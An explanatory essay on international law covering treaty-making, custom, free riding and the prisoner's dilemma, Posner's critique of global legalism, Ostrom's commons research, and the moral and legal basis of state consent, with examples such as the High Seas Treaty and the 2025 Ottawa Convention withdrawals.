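# State Consent and the Enforcement Problem in International Law

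## How states make law and why they free ride

International law is the body of rules that states accept as binding in their dealings with one another, on matters such as borders, trade, war and the use of the sea. States make most of it themselves. There is no world parliament to pass it and no world police force to enforce it. This matters little for many purposes, but it matters a lot for problems such as climate change, where every state gains from a common effort but would gain most by leaving the effort to the others.

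The *Statute of the International Court of Justice*, the founding document of the United Nations' highest court, lists the kinds of law the court applies to disputes. Treaties and custom come first, and the court relies on them most.

### Treaties and custom

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law. It can be called a convention, protocol, charter or anything else, but the parties must have meant to create legal rights and duties, as the UN Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains. The rules for making treaties are also set out in a treaty, the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which largely wrote down what states were already doing.

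The High Seas Treaty, an agreement to protect marine life in waters beyond any state's jurisdiction, is a recent example of the whole process. Negotiations took nearly two decades (Mishra, 2025, *UN 'high seas' treaty clears ratification threshold*) and ended in June 2023, when the negotiating states adopted a text. Adoption settles the wording but does not yet bind any state, including those that voted for it. Under the Vienna Convention, an international conference can adopt a text by a two-thirds vote, unless the same majority chooses a different rule.

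The state next signs the treaty, which signals that it intends to proceed. In most large treaties, signing does not yet bind the state to the terms, but the state must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to join. This duty ends once the state makes clear that it will not join.

International law binds a state through its consent, meaning its acceptance of a rule as binding on it. States usually consent to large treaties by ratifying them, which they do by depositing a formal document with the treaty's depositary, often the UN Secretary-General. The delay between signing and ratifying gives governments time to win approval at home and pass any legislation they need. Some never ratify, and Pavel (2025), in *The ethics of state consent to international law*, cites the United States, which helped negotiate the treaty behind the International Criminal Court and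 then refused to ratify it. Pavel notes that the officials who negotiate a treaty and the politicians who must approve it may see the national interest differently. A state that took no part at the start can accede later, with the same legal result as ratifying.

The last step is entry into force, which happens when the treaty's own conditions are met. The High Seas Treaty required 60 ratifications and then a wait of 120 days. *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force* (Karsu, 2026) records that Morocco supplied the sixtieth on 19 September 2025 and that the treaty took effect on 17 January 2026. It took effect only for the states that had ratified it. Others have since joined, and the hundredth became a party on 23 September 2026, according to *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (High Seas Alliance, 2026). Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith, but a state outside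 it acquires no obligations under it without consenting to them.

Custom is unwritten law and has no such procedure. The International Law Commission's *Identification of customary international law* (2018) requires both a general practice among states and acceptance of that practice as law. Governments refrain from arresting foreign ambassadors and believe the law requires this, so the rule is custom. Rolling out a red carpet for visiting presidents is also a general practice, but it is only a courtesy because no government thinks the law requires it. A treaty rule can become custom if enough states come to follow it as law, and it may then bind states that never ratified the treaty.

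Custom is better at making existing practices binding than at starting demanding new ones, because it grows out of what states generally do already. A demanding effort that hardly any state is making has no general practice behind it, so custom does not remove the need for each state to agree to it.

### What is missing

Inside a country, a legislature can bind people who opposed a law. A motorist who thinks the speed limit is too low still has to observe it. States have no legislature with a general power to bind them in this way. A conference majority can fix a treaty's wording, as noted above, but even an amendment to a treaty already in force does not, by default, bind a party that declines to accept it. The exceptions Pavel lists include decisions of the UN Security Council, custom, and a small set of rules that no state may opt out of. Consent is still the main way states acquire obligations.

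Courts are a second gap. Unlike a person sued by a neighbour, a state can often stop a case by declining to take part, because the International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction. They can do so for that one case, through a clause in a treaty, or by a standing declaration. All 193 UN members belong to the court, but only 75 states had standing declarations in force after Iceland added its own in February 2026 (Karsu, 2026, *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction*). In September 2026, Vanuatu tried to bring a dispute with France over two uninhabited Pacific islands to the court, which replied that it would take no action unless France agreed (The Straits Times, *Vanuatu tries to take island dispute with France to UN's top court*).

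Judgments also have to be enforced, and the International Court of Justice has no bailiffs or police to send, as domestic courts do. WTOP News' *World Court celebrates 80-year anniversary* (2026) notes that Russia was still attacking Ukraine in violation of one of the court's orders. The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals rather than states, has to ask governments to make its arrests. Its president told the UN General Assembly that 33 publicly known warrants remained unexecuted, according to TRT World's *ICC urges member states to enforce arrest warrants for war criminals*.

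States still often have their own reasons to keep an agreement. The gaps matter most when a state has no such reasons.

### Public goods and the temptation to free ride

Suppose ten households share an unlit private lane. A lamp costs 100 pounds and is worth 30 pounds to each household, or 300 pounds in total, because they all walk along the lane at night. If every household buys one, each receives 300 pounds of benefit from the ten lamps, pays 100, and comes out 200 pounds ahead.

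A household that buys a lamp spends 100 pounds and gets 30 pounds of benefit from it, so buying leaves it 70 pounds worse off, however many lamps the others have bought. If the other nine households buy lamps, it comes out 200 pounds ahead if it buys one too and 270 pounds ahead if it does not. The same is true for every household, so if they all act on this reasoning, nobody buys a lamp and the lane stays dark.

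The light is a public good, which means that nobody can be shut out of its benefit, whether or not they helped to provide it. Economists usually add that one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others, which is also true of lamplight. The household that walks under its neighbours' lamps is free riding, which means enjoying what others provide without contributing. The lane as a whole has a collective action problem, a situation in which all would gain if all contributed, but each gains more by not contributing.

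Cutting greenhouse gas emissions poses the same problem on a global scale. When one country cuts its emissions, it slows warming everywhere, including in countries that have cut nothing, but it bears the cost and receives only a small share of the benefit. Eric Posner (2006) argues in *International Law* that this follows from the division of the world into states. Governments answer to the people inside their borders, so they have reason to push costs onto people outside, and regional and global public goods go unprovided unless states find a way to cooperate. States have no equivalent of the local council, which could light the lane and tax all the households for the cost.

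### Two states and one decision

The standard model of this trap is the prisoner's dilemma, which comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide. It is named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Here the players are two states that share a sea and have agreed to stop letting their cities' waste run into it. Each can carry out the agreement (cooperate) or quietly skip the expense (cheat), and must choose without knowing what the other will do. In each cell of the table, the first number is how much State A's leaders value the outcome, and the second is how much State B's leaders value it.

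| | State B cooperates | State B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **State A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **State A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If State B cooperates, State A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by cheating, because cheating lets it keep its money and still have a cleaner sea. If B cheats, A gets 0 by cooperating, because it pays for a clean-up that B spoils, and 1 by cheating. A therefore does better by cheating whatever B does. The table is symmetrical, so the same is true for B. Both cheat and get 1 each, although each would prefer the 3 it would get if both cooperated.

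This outcome is also stable, because a state that switched to cooperation on its own would see its payoff fall from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not stable, because either state could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by cheating. Meeting beforehand to explain the table to each other would not help the two governments, since both already understand it. Signing a treaty does not help in itself either, because a signature does not change the payoffs.

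A court backed by police would change these payoffs. Suppose an authority above both states fined every cheat 3 points. Cheating on a cooperating neighbour would now yield 2 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. Cheating on a cheating neighbour would yield minus 2, which is less than the 0 from cooperating. Both states would therefore cooperate, and neither would be fined. Any certain penalty above 2 points would have this result, but states do not reliably face one.

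The argument depends on the order of the payoffs, but not on their exact size if the states play the game only once. If State A's own beaches were so filthy that cleaning up alone was worth 2 to it, A would do better to clean up when B cheated, and cheating would no longer be its best choice in every case. Some international problems are like that, but identifying them requires evidence about each problem. The model also includes only two states, which meet once. States that expect to deal with each other again can respond to cheating today by cheating tomorrow, which may be enough of a penalty to deter it. Having more states creates other difficulties.

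### When nobody wants to cheat

Many international rules involve no such temptation. Suppose the same two states want their ships to hear each other's distress calls, and two radio frequencies would work equally well. Each state gets 3 if both use the same frequency and 0 if they use different ones. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Without a rule, the states may well choose different frequencies, so an agreement that names one is useful. Once the agreement exists, nobody has to police it, because a state that switched on its own would drop from 3 to 0.

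States can still disagree about which frequency to use, for instance if each has already bought equipment for a different one, but the dispute ends when they settle on a frequency. In the prisoner's dilemma, each state still has an incentive to break the agreement after making it.

The difference affects how much one can conclude from states' obedience to a rule. Even entirely selfish states would be expected to obey a radio agreement almost perfectly, so their obedience is no evidence that a treaty can keep states making sacrifices. A single treaty can contain both kinds of problem. At the first conference of the High Seas Treaty, due in January 2027, members have to agree on operating rules, which is mostly a matter of coordination. Closing a rich fishing ground is closer to the dilemma, because all the fleets gain if the stock recovers, but each gains by continuing to fish while the others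 stop. The Independent's *What is the High Seas Treaty?* reports that members had not yet decided how to monitor and enforce protected areas when the treaty took effect.

### Staying out and breaking the rules

A state can fail to contribute by declining to join the agreement (a failure of participation) or by joining and then not doing what it requires (a failure of compliance). In the table above, both count as cheating because the payoffs are the same whether State A never signed or signed and ignored the terms. In law, however, only the failure of compliance is a wrong that the other parties can complain of, because a state that never joined has no obligations under the treaty.

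The United States signed the High Seas Treaty in 2023 but had not ratified it by May 2026, according to the National Law Review's *High Seas Treaty Takes Force* (2026). As a signatory, it can attend meetings as an observer but cannot vote. If the treaty restores ocean life, the United States will benefit even if it never ratifies. That alone does not make it a free rider, because governments stay out of treaties for other reasons too, and a state can protect the sea without joining a treaty. But for a state that did want to free ride, staying out would be legally safer than joining.

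An International Criminal Court warrant can go unexecuted because the suspect is in a country that never joined the court and has no duty under its treaty to make the arrest, or because a member country fails to carry out that duty. Better inspection or stiffer penalties might get the member to comply, but the non-member must first be persuaded to join, and stiffer penalties may make it less willing to do so.

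Posner argues that because there is no world government, international law can constrain states only where they overcome the collective action problem on their own. The states that make the rules would also have to punish free riders, but they are tempted to free ride themselves, and punishing others burdens the state that does it.

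## Global legalism and the argument against it

Many international lawyers expect international law to solve problems such as climate change, even though they know that the world has no legislature or police force. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, calls this expectation global legalism and argues against it in his book *The Perils of Global Legalism* (2009).

### What global legalists believe

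Posner starts with domestic legalism, which he defines broadly as the view that law and legal institutions can keep order and settle policy disputes. His model is the United States, where people take questions to court that other countries leave to politics or religion. A legalist would have judges decide on abortion by reading the Constitution, and would rather have courts set smoking policy through tort law than have legislators bargain over it. Posner suggests that people trust judges this much when a population is too diverse to share any other authority, or when its politicians are weak or unpopular and its courts are well regarded.

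American judges have a working government to enforce their rulings. Posner notes that many developing countries have constitutions that promise education or health care, and judges who write impressively about these rights but cannot enforce their judgments.

Global legalism extends the same faith to relations between states. Its holders accept that a world government is not possible in the foreseeable future, but they believe that international law can solve global collective action problems without one, or at least greatly ease them. Posner attributes six commitments to them:

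1. States should settle their political disputes by law and through legal institutions as far as possible. They should not go to war without the approval of the United Nations, for example.
2. States should make more treaties, especially treaties with many members, and make them as detailed and comprehensive as possible. Lawyers should also interpret custom generously.
3. International courts should have compulsory jurisdiction over many kinds of dispute, and their judges should be independent of governments.
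4. International bodies that resemble legislatures and executives should grow as far as they can, short of a world government.
5. International obligations should bind political institutions inside each country. American courts, for instance, should apply treaties and custom even without the approval of Congress or the president.
6. International law will inevitably grow, because larger historical forces drive it and no state controls them. Posner ascribes this belief to many global legalists, but not to all.

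Several of these would reduce the role of consent. With compulsory jurisdiction, Vanuatu could take France to court over the two disputed islands even if France didn't agree. Posner also reports a growing argument that custom binds even states that object to it. On that view, a court could settle a moral disagreement, such as one over the death penalty, by applying a rule that some of the states concerned never accepted.

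### Does anyone hold this view?

Posner says that global legalism dominates the thinking of academic international lawyers and is common among practising ones. The claim is hard to check because he describes an attitude rather than a doctrine. His preface also defines global legalism as "an excessive faith in the efficacy of international law" (quoted in Cohen 2012, *Book Review—Eric A. Posner's The Perils of Global Legalism*), and nobody would call their own faith excessive. The list of commitments does not show who is a global legalist either, because the first five are proposals that a lawyer could support in the hope of modest improvements, without believing that they would stop climate change.

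Few scholars, therefore, are likely to hold the view in quite the form Posner gives it. Sheehy and Feaver (2010) come close to saying this in a largely admiring review that shares the book's title, *The Perils of Global Legalism*. They complain that the book has a "polemic quality" because Posner sets his own study of how international law works against scholarship on how it ought to develop. If they are right, Posner and the scholars he criticizes are partly answering different questions.

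Other readers did recognise the view Posner criticises. Cohen criticises the book but writes that most international legal scholars seem to have adopted the legalist solution. Curtis Bradley of Duke Law School, in an endorsement of the book, attributes a similar assumption to many American legal academics and European elites. All of these are impressions, and a publisher chooses its endorsements, so the number of global legalists remains uncertain. Posner's argument does not depend on that number, because the claim that law can solve these problems without a government is worth testing even if few people hold it.

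The book also divides global legalists by continent. Eby, in a review also called *The Perils of Global Legalism*, quotes Posner's view that the American ones value international law so highly that they believe a state may, for practical purposes, never violate it. The Europeans, in Posner's account, think it wrong for a state even to weigh a violation against its national interest.

Posner distinguishes both groups from the scholars he agrees with, often called institutionalists, who think that international law can serve states' interests and study when its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. They ask questions such as how precise a rule should be, whether it should create a legal duty or only a political one, and whether outsiders should settle disputes about it. Posner admits that the line between these scholars and global legalists "can sometimes be obscure". They disagree about the hardest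 problems, where global legalists expect law without government to succeed and Posner doubts that it will.

### The alternatives he rejects

Posner thinks global legalism became popular partly because four other approaches to global problems had failed or looked implausible. Cohen summarises his reasons.

A world government is out of reach because the world's people are too diverse to agree on common institutions. Eby illustrates the difficulty with environmental protection, a long-term problem that industrial countries can afford to address while poorer ones struggle with hunger and disease. Economic integration, or the creation of a world market, has not worked because states still refuse to cooperate even when they acknowledge that they would gain. Ideological integration would eliminate collective action problems by bringing everyone to share certain beliefs, such as a belief in liberal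 democracy. Posner replies that dissatisfied people will always turn to other ideologies, and that states with the same principles can still find it hard to cooperate.

The last alternative is hegemony, in which one or a few dominant states keep order. Posner thinks no state is now powerful enough to do this, and many scholars dislike how it would distribute gains and losses.

The European Union is a difficult case for his argument, since its members built strong common institutions without first becoming one country. He acknowledges this, but answers that such cooperation is possible only within a region.

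### The argument in steps

The core of the book is a comparison between countries and the world. In a passage that Eby quotes, Posner reasons that if national collective action problems need national governments, then global ones would seem to need a world government. With the steps that he takes for granted written out, the argument runs:

1. Some global problems can be solved only if states act against their immediate interest.
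2. Inside a country, a government solves problems of this kind by compelling people to contribute.
3. There is no world government, and none is in prospect.
4. Law without a government cannot compel states to contribute.
5. So these global problems will be solved badly or not at all.

There is no world government, but the claim that none is coming is a forecast. Whether solving a problem requires states to act against their interests is a factual question that has to be answered separately for each problem.

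Posner's claim about national governments is partly factual and partly theoretical. Governments do compel people to pay for roads and armies, but his conclusion also requires that nothing except a government would have worked. He makes this stronger claim when he writes that national governments are "needed". He concludes only that it "seems plausible" that global problems cannot be solved, "or not very well".

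The claim that law cannot compel without a government is the most theoretical of the four. It rests on the rational-choice theory that Posner had earlier developed with Jack Goldsmith, which holds that states make and obey international law only when it serves their interests as their leaders see them. Posner concedes that his disagreement with global legalists comes partly from this choice of method. Anyone who thinks that governments sometimes obey the law because they believe they should will not accept this claim.

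The legal scholars Harold Koh and Anne-Marie Slaughter offer a different answer to the enforcement problem. They argue that campaign groups, international institutions and other bodies besides governments help get states to comply. According to Cohen, Posner replies that neither of them explains how or when this happens, and that such groups have no clear incentive to press for compliance with international law in general. An environmental group, for example, has reason to defend a treaty on whaling but not one on extradition.

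Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because states that nobody can compel might still contribute for another reason, such as fear that their partners would stop cooperating with them. In an essay about the book for the website Rorotoko, Posner repeats that states have trouble punishing violators. But that difficulty varies by agreement, so the general argument cannot settle whether states will contribute.

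Cohen objects to the whole comparison, arguing that governing states differs from governing citizens. The objection is reasonable, but she does not explain why the difference would make a government less necessary. Posner also has a precedent for the comparison. He writes in the Rorotoko essay that he came to international law from studying friendships, families and businesses, much of which governments leave alone. This background fits poorly with his claim that national problems need national governments, because people evidently cooperate in some parts of life without one.

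### Commons without a government in charge

The best evidence against that claim comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people share pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation water. These are common-pool resources, which means it is hard to keep people out and whatever one user takes is unavailable to the others. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that the users of such a resource would inevitably ruin it because each ignores the harm to the rest. He proposed either government control or private ownership as the remedy.

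Ostrom, Burger and colleagues (1999), in *Revisiting the Commons*, reject the claim that the ruin of a commons is inevitable. In one example, they compare 97 farmer-owned irrigation systems in Nepal with 21 government-owned ones. The farmers built theirs from mud, stone and trees, while the government used concrete and steel. The measure is cropping intensity, which is 100 per cent when farmers use all the land for one full season and 200 per cent when they use it for two.

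| | Farmer-owned | Government-owned |
|---|---|---|
| **Land nearest the water source** | 246% | 208% |
| **Land at the far end** | 237% | 182% |

The far end matters most because farmers there receive only the water left by those upstream. Intensity falls by 9 points between the two ends in the farmers' systems and by 26 points in the government's. The farmers upstream could have taken more and evidently held back. Government ownership still went with less water at the far end after the researchers allowed for slope, system size, differences in income and other water sources, so easier terrain alone does not explain the result.

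Ostrom and colleagues also describe grassland that stretches across Russia, China and Mongolia. Russia and China moved herders into permanent settlements on state-owned collectives, and China later divided the pasture among households. Mongolia let its herders continue to hold land as groups and move with the seasons. About three-quarters of the Russian pasture had degraded, compared with more than a third of the Chinese and a tenth of the Mongolian. Hardin's two remedies, state control and private property, both did worse than the group tenure he expected to fail.

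These users enforced their rules themselves. According to Ensia, an environmental magazine, the principles that Ostrom drew from long-lasting commons include clear boundaries, monitors who answer to the users, and penalties for those who break the rules. A laboratory experiment, *Learning from regulatory failure* (2024), offers similar evidence. Nearly all of its groups agreed on how to conserve a shared pool of tokens, but only about a third set up penalties. The groups with penalties reached a median score of 398 tokens, compared with 358 for the rest. However, the groups chose whether to have penalties, so the more cooperative ones may simply have been readier to adopt them.

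Ostrom's evidence therefore refutes the idea that only a government can make people contribute. It does not show whether anyone can do so without a government, since Nepal and Mongolia are states, and the Mongolian herders kept their system because their government allowed it. Ostrom and colleagues acknowledge that most of the successful cases are within a single country, and that users find it hard to enforce their rules if the authorities do not recognise their right to make them.

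The political theorist Jane Mansbridge develops this point in *The Role of the State in Governing the Commons* (2014), which identifies four roles for the state in Ostrom's own work. The state can threaten to impose a solution if users fail to agree, supply neutral information, provide a place to negotiate enforceable agreements, and help monitor and punish. No state exists at the international level to do any of these things.

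*Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum, summarizes the economist Scott Barrett's contrast between Ostrom's institutions, which succeeded locally, and treaties, which states need not join and can withdraw from if they do. Barrett (2000) adds that compliance is also voluntary to some extent.

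This reply does not cover every case. The CGO's *Contracting and the Commons* points out that many of the communities Ostrom studied had weak or dysfunctional governments, or none at all. If so, a state in the background helps but is not necessary.

A better reason to doubt that her results apply worldwide is that users of a commons under group property can exclude outsiders. Farmers can deny water to a neighbour who will not help maintain the canal, but members of a climate treaty cannot deny a cooler climate to a state that stays out. Ostrom and colleagues add that larger numbers make it harder to agree on rules and enforce them, and that cultural differences make it harder to find common interests. They also note that a government can hold out for special privileges before joining a treaty, because a treaty requires each state's assent.

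The number of participants may be the least of these. Ostrom and colleagues count the world's then 6 billion inhabitants, but fewer than 200 states negotiate treaties, no more than the population of a village. Posner argues that effective international law becomes less likely as the number of states grows. The legal scholar Joel Trachtman, whose review Cohen cites, replies that Posner has no theory or evidence for this, and that cooperation might just as plausibly stay the same or increase.

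In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, Ostrom proposed that small and medium-sized units of government take responsibility for cutting emissions, linked by shared information and by monitoring at every level. They would not have to wait for a single global treaty. But cities have the same incentive to free ride as states do.

Posner's second premise is too strong as he words it. People can sometimes solve these problems without a government if they can watch one another and punish or exclude those who do not contribute. A weaker version of the argument against global legalism survives, which is that global problems will go unsolved unless states can also monitor one another and punish or exclude those that do not contribute.

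### What Posner concedes

Posner accepts that international law is robust and desirable when it solves coordination problems, such as those in communication and transport. Barrett (2016) similarly describes the international system as very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination.

Posner also concedes that the international trade system has worked well and that the United Nations has earned a measure of respect. He says that states have occasionally used international courts successfully in narrow disputes, but are unlikely to support a court that takes on the hardest questions of justice. Trade is not purely a coordination problem, since a government may be tempted to protect its own industries while others open their markets. But states can withhold market access from a partner that breaks the rules, which they cannot do with a stable climate.

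Cohen mainly complains that Posner offers nothing to replace global legalism. He says states should concentrate on less ambitious forms of law that take national interests seriously, but Cohen thinks readers can only guess what these would be. She adds that nobody proposes to abolish domestic criminal law because it sometimes fails. This comparison misses Posner's point, because he is not calling for abolition and he objects to the lack of dependable enforcement, which domestic criminal law usually has. Her complaint about alternatives is stronger, because a government that accepted his whole argument would distrust ambitious treaties but still need a way to tell which ones are too ambitious.

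## What state consent is and why the law rests on it

No state has to join a treaty, however many others do. This makes collective action harder, because a state that wants to free ride can stay out. States have kept the requirement of consent anyway, and its defenders give moral and practical reasons for it.

### What counts as consent

Besson (2016), in *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making*, complains that legal writers seldom define consent. Some use the word for a state's free will and others for its acceptance of a rule. Besson uses it for acceptance. The difference matters because a state can accept a rule it does not want. When developing countries joined the World Trade Organization, they had to accept its agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS). According to Guzman (2012), in *Against Consent*, most would have preferred to do without it. Their consent was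 still valid, even if it expressed what *Consenting Is Not Willing* calls "a reluctant will".

Consent in this sense is something a state does, such as ratifying a treaty. What its leaders privately think of the treaty does not affect whether the state is bound by it. Besson notes in *Consenting to International Law* that one can also think of consent as a legal power that a state uses to change its own obligations and usually those of others.

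If a state does not object to a custom while it is forming, Besson counts that silence as tacit consent. But Follesdal points out in *The Significance of State Consent* that such consent is hard to tell apart from giving in or not paying attention. Ratifying a treaty leaves much less doubt that a state has consented.

The Vienna Convention invalidates consent that another state obtained by fraud, by bribing a negotiator, or by threatening or using force in breach of the UN Charter. It does not include trade pressure among these grounds. Follesdal adds that an aggressor may have to keep a peace treaty that it signed only under threat, if the threat was lawful under the Charter.

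### The *Wimbledon* and the *Lotus*

Pavel finds the classic statements of the doctrine in two judgments about ships by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice.

In 1921, Germany refused to let the steamship *Wimbledon* carry munitions for Poland through the Kiel Canal. The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to ships of all nations at peace with it. Germany argued that it could not have signed away its right to stay neutral in the war between Poland and Soviet Russia. The Permanent Court of International Justice disagreed in 1923, reasoning that a state does not give up its sovereignty by accepting a treaty obligation, because the right to make such commitments is part of being sovereign. Germany had accepted the terms at Versailles under the threat of renewed war, so the case also shows that consent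 could bind a state even when given reluctantly.

In 1926, the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight people died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch. France argued that Turkey needed a rule permitting the prosecution, but the Permanent Court of International Justice asked whether any rule forbade it. The court found none and ruled for Turkey in 1927. It said that the rules that bind states "emanate from their own free will", so a court cannot presume that a state's freedom is limited.

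This leaves states free to act by default wherever they have not agreed on a rule. Guzman gives the example of a state that pollutes a river flowing into another state. Unless a treaty or custom forbids the pollution, the downstream state has to bribe, shame or otherwise persuade its neighbour to stop, and the neighbour negotiates from a stronger position because the law allows it to pollute.

### Joining on conditions

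Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties or rights for an outside state without that state's consent. Article 26 requires the parties to a treaty to perform it in good faith.

Adopting, signing and ratifying a treaty are separate steps, so a state has several chances to drop out before the treaty binds it. Pavel remarks that it is redundant to ask the same state to agree so many times.

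A state can also accept only part of a treaty by making a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of a particular rule for that state. Article 19 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to make a reservation when it signs or joins a treaty, unless the treaty forbids the reservation, permits only specified reservations that do not include it, or has an object and purpose incompatible with it. For example, a state could not join a ban on torture while reserving the right to torture. When a state validly excludes a rule, the rule does not apply between that state and the other members, but it still applies among the others.

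Pavel reports that the Vienna Convention clause with the most reservations is Article 66, which covers how to settle disputes over whether a treaty is invalid. Cuba, China, Russia and others objected that it would let one party take another to court without the other's consent. Pavel thinks such reservations make states less safe, because a state coerced into signing a treaty needs an impartial body to rule that it was coerced, and the reservations take that body away.

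### Leaving a treaty

A state that changes its mind cannot leave a treaty just by announcing that it no longer consents. Article 54 lets it leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties agree.

Some treaties have no exit clause. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot leave such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A state that has this right must give at least twelve months' notice. In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that North Korea would need the agreement of every other party.

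Article 62 lets a state invoke a fundamental change of circumstances to leave a treaty, but its conditions are strict. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the original circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. Hungary invoked this ground to end a treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 1997, although communism had collapsed in both countries since they signed the treaty.

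An exit clause is much easier to use. In 2025, five European states invoked the one in the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines. The convention permits no reservations, so a member cannot keep mines for one dangerous border, but any member may leave on six months' notice if it explains its reasons.

| | Gave notice | Ceased to be a member |
|---|---|---|
| **Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania** | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
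| **Finland** | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| **Poland** | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five border Russia, and they explained their withdrawal in similar terms. They said the military threat had grown since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and they wanted to be free to use mines in their defence. Russia never joined the convention, so it had no duties under it. None of the five had to meet the conditions of Article 62, because the convention's own exit clause allowed them to withdraw.

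Under the clause's one exception, a state that is at war when the six months end remains a member until the war is over. Ukraine, which was at war, declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention instead of withdrawing. The convention has no provision for suspension. In peacetime, though, a member is never committed for more than the next six months.

### Why agreements bind at all

The judges in the *Lotus* case traced international law to the will of states, which only partly explains why the law binds them. Estonia had to obey the Ottawa Convention while it was a member because it had agreed to it and because states must keep their agreements. Lawyers call this rule *pacta sunt servanda*, and it appears in Article 26 of the Vienna Convention.

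Estonia's agreement to the Vienna Convention cannot explain why it has to keep its treaties, because that agreement is binding only if states already have to keep their agreements. An earlier promise to keep promises would have the same problem. France and the United States have never ratified the Convention, and they still have to keep their treaties.

The legal philosopher Liam Murphy concludes that it is incoherent to base the sources of international law on consent. H. L. A. Hart made a similar objection decades earlier. Murphy thinks it is coherent to make the more modest claim that, given the sources we have, no state acquires a legal obligation without consenting to it. He considers this claim false today, though perhaps it was once true.

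In *Law Beyond the State*, a reply to Murphy, Besson (2017) accepts the regress argument but denies that it makes consent unimportant. For example, a treaty with many members is valid law even if Brazil never joins, but Brazil's consent determines whether the treaty binds Brazil. Besson also defends the modest claim, arguing that the exceptions Murphy cites, such as the customs that bind new states, depend on consent more than he allows.

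Her main reply succeeds, because a rule can require consent without itself resting on consent. But the regress does refute the *Lotus* formula, read literally, since at least one rule must bind states whether or not they have agreed to it. Defenders of consent therefore have to explain why binding a state without its consent would be wrong or unwise, rather than impossible.

Follesdal offers a way to stop the regress. A state that consents to a treaty deliberately leads others to rely on its consent. If one state scraps its missiles because its neighbour has promised to do the same, the neighbour wrongs that state by keeping its own missiles. The duty comes from a moral principle against manipulating others in this way, so it does not need an earlier agreement. This explains why states ought to keep their word, but not why a state's consent should be needed before others apply a rule to it.

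### Self-government

One argument for requiring state consent is that a people should make its own laws. On this view, which Pavel sets out before criticising it, a state's freedom has no value in itself but protects its citizens' ability to govern themselves. The view holds that outsiders should not impose a rule on a country even for its own good, just as they should not run the life of a competent adult.

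The landmine withdrawals fit this argument well. The parliaments of all five countries approved them by large majorities, and the right to leave meant that voters in 2025 were not bound by a decision made when Russia seemed less dangerous.

Dictatorships are a problem for the view that a treaty binds because it expresses the will of the citizens, since on that view a dictator's signature should not bind anybody. Yet other states expect dictatorships to keep their treaties, and Follesdal thinks they have good reason to when the treaty concerns climate change, piracy or human rights. Pavel suggests that the law can respect a people's capacity to govern itself in future even if the people cannot do so now. That gives outsiders a reason not to impose rules on the country, but it does not make the dictator's choices the people's own.

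The argument is also weaker when a decision affects people elsewhere. A state that refuses to cut its emissions is choosing for people in other countries, who have no vote there. Pavel points out that when states fail to act together on climate change, each government is also less able to protect its own people from the effects, and so has less of the control over its affairs that consent was supposed to secure.

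### Protection for weak states

Besson bases her argument on equality. Citizens of a democracy often disagree reasonably about what the law should be, and they decide by majority vote, without everyone's consent. It might seem that states should do the same.

She replies that individuals, not states, have a claim to count equally, and some states contain far more people than others. If every state had one vote, Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, would count for as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion. She also thinks that a worldwide democracy of individuals is not yet possible, because people in different countries do not have equal stakes in common decisions. For now, states are the only large institutions that can answer directly to their people. Requiring each democratic state's consent is therefore the best available way to give its citizens an equal voice, and it helps small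 states resist domination by large ones.

In this theory, international law gets its authority mainly from helping states act together despite their disagreements. A state can exempt itself from a rule by refusing consent, but only if the state meets minimal democratic standards and the rule does not protect basic political equality or absolute rights such as freedom from torture.

Besson's argument deals with the problem of dictatorships, but it justifies a narrower rule than the existing one, which gives a dictatorship the same right as a democracy to refuse a treaty.

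The claim about weak states is only partly right, because a right to refuse also protects strong ones. When Vanuatu tried to take France to court over the two Pacific islands, the consent rule protected France. The right is also of little use to a country that is in no position to refuse, as many developing countries found with TRIPS. Besson herself requires consent to be free, fair and informed, and many treaties would probably not meet that standard.

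Still, weak states could easily be worse off without the right to refuse consent. The UN Security Council can bind states that have not agreed to a particular decision, and each of its five permanent members can veto its decisions. Pavel notes that the Council has referred Sudan and Libya to the International Criminal Court, but never a permanent member.

### Consent and the legitimacy of courts

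A traditional objection to John Locke's theory of government by consent is that hardly any citizens have actually consented to their government. States, however, do sign and ratify treaties. In *The Legitimating Role of Consent in International Law*, Lister (2011) uses a Lockean theory to argue that actual consent is a possible and appropriate way to legitimate much of international law, except for the few rules that no state may reject.

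Lister applies the argument to courts. In a passage Pavel quotes, he says their jurisdiction should mostly depend on the consent of the states before them. He thinks that courts need a justification for their authority, that consent is the best one, and that courts cannot hope to be effective without consent. International judges have long accepted the principle. Romano (2007) notes that the Permanent Court considered the principle so well established that it offered no evidence for it.

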